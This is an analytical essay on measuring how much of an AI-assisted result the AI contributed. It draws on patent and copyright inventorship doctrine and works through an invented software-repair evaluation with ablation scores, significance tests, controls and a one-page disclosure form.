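Whether the mathematician conceived the hint proof therefore depends on how much work the hint left for the AI. An evaluator could test this by giving the same hint to a weaker AI, which would stand in for patent law's person of ordinary skill. If the weaker AI finishes the proof in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 12 for the stronger one, the hint contained most of the solution. If it fails in all 20, the stronger AI probably supplied more than routine work. The evaluator should choose the weaker AI before running the test, because that choice largely determines what counts as routine.

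Perhaps neither side conceived the whole proof, because the AI never thought of the substitution and the mathematician might have had no idea how to get from it to the theorem. The American patent guidance that applied until November 2025 suited such cases better, because its test was whether each person had made a significant contribution. Harness IP's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that someone who developed "an essential building block" of an invention could qualify, which describes the hint well. Fish & Richardson's *USPTO Says AI-Assisted Inventions Not Categorically Unpatentable in New Guidance* says that someone who constructed a prompt to elicit a particular solution could also qualify, while someone who only presented a problem might not.

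The USPTO withdrew that approach because an AI can't legally be a joint inventor. That rule doesn't bind evaluators, so they can still use the approach.

Patent law also helps with the retry proof because it distinguishes making something from recognising it. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) cites court decisions that an "unrecognized accidental creation" is not enough for conception. At least one inventor must have recognised and appreciated the invention. The AI wrote a correct proof on its 601st attempt, but it had been just as confident about the other 600. The mathematician, who created none of the proof, was the one who recognised it.

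This suggests reporting two figures for any AI that needs many attempts: how often it produces a correct answer, and how well it can tell which answers are correct. For the retry proof, these would be 1 in 600 and no better than chance. An AI with the same success rate could have worked alone if it could reliably tell when it had succeeded.

Conception is still hard to use as a measure, because it happens in someone's mind and is either present or absent. The USPTO doesn't test it much, and normally takes the named inventors at their word. When Stephen Thaler tried to patent an invention in Germany that he attributed to his AI system DABUS, the Federal Court of Justice accepted a form with additional information about how the invention came about. Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, criticises the court's approach to inventorship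 as "surface-level".

### What the law leaves out

Copyright rightly disregards ideas, because a mathematician who owned the idea of a substitution could stop everyone else from using it. But most evaluations of research ability are about ideas. The problem also arises when an AI suggests the substitution and a mathematician writes the proof. The mathematician is then the sole author in copyright law, although the AI may have made the discovery.

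Copyright law also sets a threshold for authorship, while evaluators usually need to measure how much a person contributed. If last year's AI needed ten hints to prove a certain kind of theorem and this year's needs two, the AI has become much more autonomous. But the text of the proof may have the same legal status in both years, because giving ideas as hints, whether ten or two, would not make the person its author.

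Another difference is that copyright protects form, while evaluators mostly grade function. If an AI proves a theorem and a mathematician rewrites the whole proof, the new text has a human author but contains no new mathematics. Similarly, two programs can share no lines of code and pass exactly the same tests.

The lack of a human author doesn't show that the AI could have done the work alone. The U.S. Copyright Office mentions a decision that copyright couldn't protect photographs taken by a monkey, but that decision wasn't evidence that the monkey understood photography. The International Trademark Association gave the Office a simpler example, a program that fills each pixel with a random colour, producing a picture that has no author and shows no ability.

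An AI's legal status can also change while its capabilities stay the same. India's copyright office registered the *Starry Night* picture in 2020 with the AI tool as a co-author, then issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later. In July 2021 an Australian court accepted DABUS as an inventor. *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors* (Kim, Drexl and colleagues, 2021) says the decision only "appears ground-breaking at first sight", and an appeal court reversed it in 2022.

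American patent officials have said much the same about their own rule. Their 2024 guidance says that the decisions against Thaler "are not a recognition of any limits" on AI, and that an AI may do things that would make a human an inventor. But Thaler's description of DABUS isn't evidence that it did such things. *'AI-Generated Inventions'* (2020) says it is unclear how an AI could be said to generate inventions autonomously, or how such inventions differ from others that people develop with computers. An evaluator would want to see DABUS produce another invention while somebody recorded what Thaler contributed.

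### Who gains from overstating what?

A copyright applicant gains by overstating the human contribution, because copyright protects only that part, while a developer advertising an AI gains by understating it. So their accounts of the same work will tend to err in opposite directions. A company that tells investors AI wrote 80% of its code may have to exclude much of that code from a copyright claim. If it later registers all of the code as its employees' work, it would need to explain at least one of the two statements.

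Patent applications have the same bias as copyright applications. An engineer will get no patent if they name an AI as the inventor, but will probably face no questions if they leave it out. Patent records will therefore tend to understate what AI contributed, so the absence of AI inventors in them is not evidence about AI's abilities.

People can have reasons to emphasise either the AI's role or the human's. Thaler described his systems as working alone because he wanted courts to recognise them as authors and inventors. Developers who boast of autonomy to customers may prefer to emphasise human help when a regulator asks whether their model has crossed a danger threshold. Mathematicians can gain publicity by crediting an AI with their results. An evaluator therefore has to consider both who wrote an account and who it was for.

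A statement against its author's interests deserves more weight. OpenAI's admission that its staff had suggested strategies for the First Proof problems is better evidence of human help than a competitor's accusation would be. Similarly, a copyright applicant's admission that an AI generated the pictures is good evidence of the AI's part, but the applicant's account of a creative vision needs support from drafts and prompts.

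### What evaluators can borrow

Although the tests themselves transfer badly, some of the procedures around them are useful.

The Copyright Office assesses the parts of a mixed work separately, as it did with *Zarya of the Dawn*. Tian and Narayanan do the same for mathematics. They also distinguish who produced an argument from who verified it, so a proof that an AI wrote is still the AI's after a person has checked it. Under this approach, the record for the retry proof would list the AI as the source of the argument and the mathematician as its checker. The record for the hint proof would list the substitution as human and the remaining steps as the AI's.

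Mukherjee and Chang argue that when a person and an AI agent repeatedly respond to each other's work, their contributions become impossible to separate in many cases, and the law may have to treat them as equivalent. They are probably right about a finished document with no record of how it was made. Tian and Narayanan similarly concede that a description of the whole paper is acceptable for long collaborations. But an evaluator, unlike a court, can often run a replay test. This shows whether the AI needed the help, though it doesn't divide the credit for contributions that can't be separated.

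Records made during the work are as valuable to evaluators as they were to the Beijing Internet Court, which rejected Zhou's later reconstruction. When the records are incomplete, evaluators could follow Tian and Narayanan, who put an asterisk on any classification they inferred from context rather than found in the authors' own account.

A duty to disclose also carries over, but the legal exemption for trivial amounts does not. If that exemption applied to human help, AI developers could leave out the sentence that made the hint proof possible. Without the exemption, they would have to disclose every message that contained any information about the problem, however short. Anyone who thought a message was unimportant could show that it was by running the AI without it.

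Finally, someone who claims a legal right usually has to prove it. Zhou lost for lack of evidence, and nobody had to show that the AI had done everything. In AI evaluation, the claim is usually that the AI worked alone, so the developer would have to show what people contributed. Without records of the prompts and the number of attempts, an evaluator would report the AI's autonomy as unknown, even if the result is correct.

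A safety assessment has to reverse the burden of proof. A developer may argue that its model is safe because it can't complete a cyberattack without expert guidance. An evaluator who assumed the model lacked autonomy until somebody demonstrated it would be accepting this argument without evidence. The developer should have to run the model without the guidance, with a good harness and enough attempts, and show that it fails.

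## What would an evaluation that separates the contributions look like?

In this invented example, a company advertises that its AI "repairs two thirds of difficult software faults". The figure comes from sessions in which an experienced programmer guided the AI, chose among its repairs and edited the chosen one. An outside evaluator wants to know how many faults the AI would have repaired without the programmer.

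There are 100 faults, each with a written report from a user. A repair succeeds if the program then passes tests that neither the AI nor the programmer can see.

### Before the first run

The evaluator first rewrites the claim so that the results could contradict it, for example, "After receiving the fault report, the system repairs about two thirds of these faults with no human help." *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends freezing claims before any checking starts, so that nobody can swap a hard claim for an easier one. In the paper's example, software checked the statement that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$ for $x\ge 0$ is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e\approx0.3679$, so the statement is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The software tested both readings and left the choice to a person. The evaluator has to settle the meaning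 of an ambiguous fault report before the run. Otherwise, a programmer who clarifies it during the run gives the AI help that nobody planned to count.

The evaluator draws the 100 faults at random from 400 that users reported after the model's training ended. The random draw prevents anyone from picking easy faults, and the reporting dates make it unlikely that the model has seen the real repairs. The prompt contains the user's report and a page of general instructions. The developers finish the instructions and the harness before they see any of the faults.

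The evaluators also have to set the selection rule in advance. In every condition, the AI writes eight repairs for each fault, and the first one counts except in conditions where the programmer is allowed to choose. When choosing, the programmer sees all eight repairs but no results from the hidden tests.

Finally, the evaluator starts logging every prompt, message, tool call and crash, and the minutes the programmer spends. Jiang and colleagues cite audits which found that many evaluations of AI agents omit failed, crashed or skipped runs, and that counting them differently can materially change the scores. This evaluation counts a crash as a failure.

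In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) instruct their AI research agents to change one variable per experiment. The evaluator follows the same rule and adds one kind of help at a time.

### Six scores

The plain loop is minimal software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The harness adds memory, a way to write tests and an automatic checker. In the neutral condition, software sends the AI "Please continue" as many times as the programmer messaged the AI about the same fault, so the programmer's sessions must come first.

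| Condition | Repaired, out of 100 | Change | What the score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 12 | | "With only basic software, the model repairs 12% of these faults." |
| Fixed harness | 30 | +18 | "The AI system repairs 30% without human help." |
| Neutral messages added | 34 | +4 | "It repairs 34% if something tells it to continue." |
| Programmer's real messages instead | 52 | +18 | "It repairs 52% with an experienced programmer's guidance." |
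| Programmer's choice among eight repairs | 61 | +9 | "It repairs 61% if the programmer also picks the answer." |
| Programmer's edits | 66 | +5 | "The programmer and the AI together repair 66%." |

The company's figure is accurate for the team, but the AI's unaided score is 30. The AI wrote nearly all of the code in every condition, so measuring its share of the lines would not have revealed the difference between the two scores.

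If the gain from neutral messages is real, the company could build them into the harness and claim 34%. It might also be able to automate some of the selection. If the AI scores 58% when it chooses among the same eight repairs itself, the programmer's judgement adds only 3 points.

The gain from editing depends on what the tests measure. If graders also scored how easy the code was to read, editing would probably count for more. Jiang and colleagues report that in the third round of First Proof, the leading system met the standard for correctness on nine problems but got full marks for exposition on only four.

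### Could the four points be noise?

The standard error of a score of 34 out of 100 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.34\times0.66}{100}}\approx0.047,$$

or about 5 points. If the evaluator repeated the test on many fresh sets of 100 similar faults, about two thirds of the scores would fall within 5 points of the system's true rate. If the scores of 30 and 34 came from different sets of faults, the standard error of the difference would be 6.6 points, so a gain of 4 could easily be chance.

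The evaluator used the same 100 faults both times, which allows a paired comparison that counts only the faults where the result changed. Suppose that with neutral messages the AI repaired 10 faults it had failed on before, and failed on 6 it had repaired before. If the messages made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses give a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time. Even if the AI had repaired four new faults and still repaired all the earlier ones, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

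If the programmer's real messages, by contrast, gained 22 faults and lost 4 compared with the neutral messages, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 1,900 tests.

Measuring the noise directly also helps. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had AI models review 150 real conference submissions, changing only each paper's statement about its use of AI. They got two reviews of every version because a reviewer can rate the same paper differently the second time. When they simulated which papers would lose their place, they subtracted the rejections that a second review of the unchanged paper would have caused. The evaluator can likewise run the fixed harness twice. If the second run scores 33 and a dozen individual results change, a gain of 4 points is not evidence that neutral messages help.

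Choice and editing don't have this problem, because the evaluator compares versions from the same session. The programmer's edits definitely rescued five repairs here, but they might rescue more or fewer in another set of 100.

### Changing the order

The programmer's messages appear to contribute twice as much as the programmer's choices, 18 points against 9, but the evaluator added the messages first. To check whether the order matters, the evaluator has a second programmer, who hasn't seen the faults, choose among the eight repairs that the AI wrote after neutral messages.

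| | First repair counts | Programmer chooses among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral messages | 34 | 50 |
| Real messages | 52 | 61 |

If choice comes first, it adds 16 points and the messages add 11. The two kinds of help rescue some of the same faults, and whichever comes first gets the credit for them. The evaluator should therefore report that the messages added 11 to 18 points and choice added 9 to 16. (The Shapley value would average each pair, giving 14.5 and 12.5.)

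The harness and the messages need the same check, because a programmer can do some of the harness's work, such as telling the AI to test its repair. If the programmer's messages raised the plain loop's score to 45, the harness would add only 7 points with a programmer present, compared with 18 without one.

### Two controls for the hints

The scores so far don't show how much of each solution was in the programmer's messages. To measure this, the evaluator gives the same help to a weaker model and to comparable programmers who have no AI.

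Many of the original messages would make no sense to either, because they reply to something the AI wrote. Somebody who hasn't seen the controls' results therefore rewrites them as self-contained hints. The original AI also gets these hints in fresh runs, so that all the scores are comparable. Suppose it repairs 50 faults with them. The controls could then come out in four ways:

| Weaker model with the hints | Programmers with the hints but no AI | Likely explanation |
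|---|---|---|
| About 50 | About 50 | The hints contained most of the solutions |
| About 50 | Far fewer | The remaining work suited AI, but didn't need this particular model |
| Far fewer | About 50 | Programmers could have finished the repairs, so the AI mainly saved labour |
| Far fewer | Far fewer | The AI added something that neither control could supply |

Each control also needs a score without the hints, because hints add little if they only raise the number of faults a model repairs from 48 to 50. Programmers can't forget a hint, so one group should work with the hints and another without.

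Suppose the weaker model goes from 8 to 18 with the hints, and the programmers from 15 to 27. The hints helped both, but neither came close to 50, so the AI contributed a great deal. This conclusion depends on the time limit. The programmers had 20 minutes per fault, the same human time as in the original sessions. If they reach 48 with a full day per fault, the AI's main contribution was speed.

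### A discovery that happens once

An evaluator can't run 100 trials of the first proof of a famous conjecture but can still run the AI again. What the evaluator learns depends on what is repeated. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between rebuilding a released formal proof, rerunning the documented workflow, and independently reconstructing the argument. Rebuilding the proof checks that it is valid, but only a new run of the AI can show whether the AI needed help.

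As in the graded-hint test, the model has to predate the announcement and have no web access. Jiang and colleagues describe a much stricter test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture in number theory from its elementary statement alone, without outside data or theory. Sarnak's article doesn't report anyone trying it.

The evaluator can also test the AI on similar problems. Specialists might choose 20 open problems they consider about as hard as the original, before anyone runs the AI on them. If the AI solves five without help, it becomes more plausible that it made the original discovery without help. If it solves none, the discovery may have been a rare success, or the specialists may have chosen harder problems.

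The full transcript is the only direct evidence of what happened. Eigner and colleagues propose turning it into a *dialog report*, which quotes the person word for word and counts the corrections, by either the person or the AI, that changed the next technical step, the scope or the standard for accepting a result. It also lists the turning points, with the human and AI contributions to each in separate columns. It gives no overall AI share. Eigner and colleagues did not produce a dialog report for their own example, so the method's reliability is unknown.

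Some transcripts are too long for anyone to read. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to Jiang and colleagues. An evaluator could start with the messages from OpenAI's staff and trace what the agents did with each one.

### What disclosure forms leave out

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the conference's disclosure form. Authors gave a letter to each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing.

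| Letter | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| A | At least 95% human |
| B | 50–95% human |
| C | 50–95% AI |
| D | At least 95% AI |

Separate letters for each stage improve on one percentage for the whole paper, but the form doesn't define the unit. *LECTOR* (2025), for example, got a D for writing and explains that people did only formatting and specific tasks "that AI could not complete after multiple iterations". That may well be less than 5% of the work, but the paper might not have been finished without it. The letters can also be wrong. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) has an A for data analysis next to a statement that AI did all of it, perhaps because somebody read the scale backwards.

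Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* also lists an overall autonomy score out of 12, which is consistent with counting A as 0 and D as 3. On that scale, a paper gets 3 points whether an AI produced only the hypothesis or only the write-up, with humans doing the rest.

AI did at least 95% of every stage in 23.3% of the complete submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to have more human involvement. This is weak evidence, because 14.9% is only about seven papers. AI did most of the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers, which is practically no difference.

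Other forms have authors report tasks instead of shares. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses or supplied critical ingredients of a proof. It only recommends disclosing brainstorming and the discovery of research topics, although a paper's central idea could come from either. Feige (2026) proposes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that authors judge whether a person who did what the AI did would deserve co-authorship. This takes account of an idea's importance, but authors would be judging their own papers.

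None of these three covers how many attempts failed, who selected the result or what the AI would have achieved without help. The checklist by Jiang and colleagues covers failed attempts, selection decisions and human interventions, but not a score with the interventions removed.

Voluntary disclosure has similar gaps. Tian and Narayanan examined 24 AI-assisted results in information theory. For 11 of them, they couldn't tell whether the AI had worked from a direct prompt, in a long conversation or in an automated harness. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) praises the publication of the full two-page prompt behind a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, but notes that the model's version remained secret. Nobody can repeat the run without knowing which version was used.

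Honest disclosure may also lower a paper's ratings. All six AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested gave lower average ratings when a paper's statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it described an AI agent running the research under human review. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research didn't significantly lower ratings. The study used one main wording for each level of AI use and didn't test human reviewers. Still, authors who expect an AI reviewer have a reason to describe an agent as an assistant.

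### A one-page reporting form

The form below shows the results of the invented evaluation. For a single discovery, the scores would come from fresh runs and similar problems. The evaluator should write "not measured" for anything they didn't test, so that readers don't mistake a blank for zero.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | After receiving the fault report, the system repairs about two thirds of these faults with no human help |
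| Grading | Hidden tests, pass or fail |
| Tasks | 100 faults drawn at random from 400, all reported after the model's training ended |
| System | Versions of the model and harness, tools, spending limit, and the date when developers stopped changing the harness |
| Help in the prompt | The user's report and general instructions, attached in full; no hints |
| Help during the work | One programmer with ten years' experience, 33 hours, 210 messages: 40 permissions, 55 retries, 60 error reports, 45 directions, 10 partial solutions |
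| Selection | One of eight repairs per fault, chosen by the programmer without test results, under a rule set in advance |
| Editing | 61 repaired before, 66 after; all edits attached |
| Scores as help was added | 12, 30, 34, 52, 61, 66; standard errors of 3 to 5 points |
| Effect of order | Messages add 11 to 18 points, choice adds 9 to 16 |
| Controls with the hints | Original AI 50, weaker model 18, programmers without AI 27 |
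| Failed or lost runs | Three crashes, counted as failures; no runs excluded |
| Log | Complete; public except for customers' data |
| Interests | The company paid; the outside evaluator ran the tests and completed the form |
| Finding | The claim is false. The system repaired 30 of the 100 faults without human help, and 66 with a programmer who guided it, chose among its repairs and edited them |
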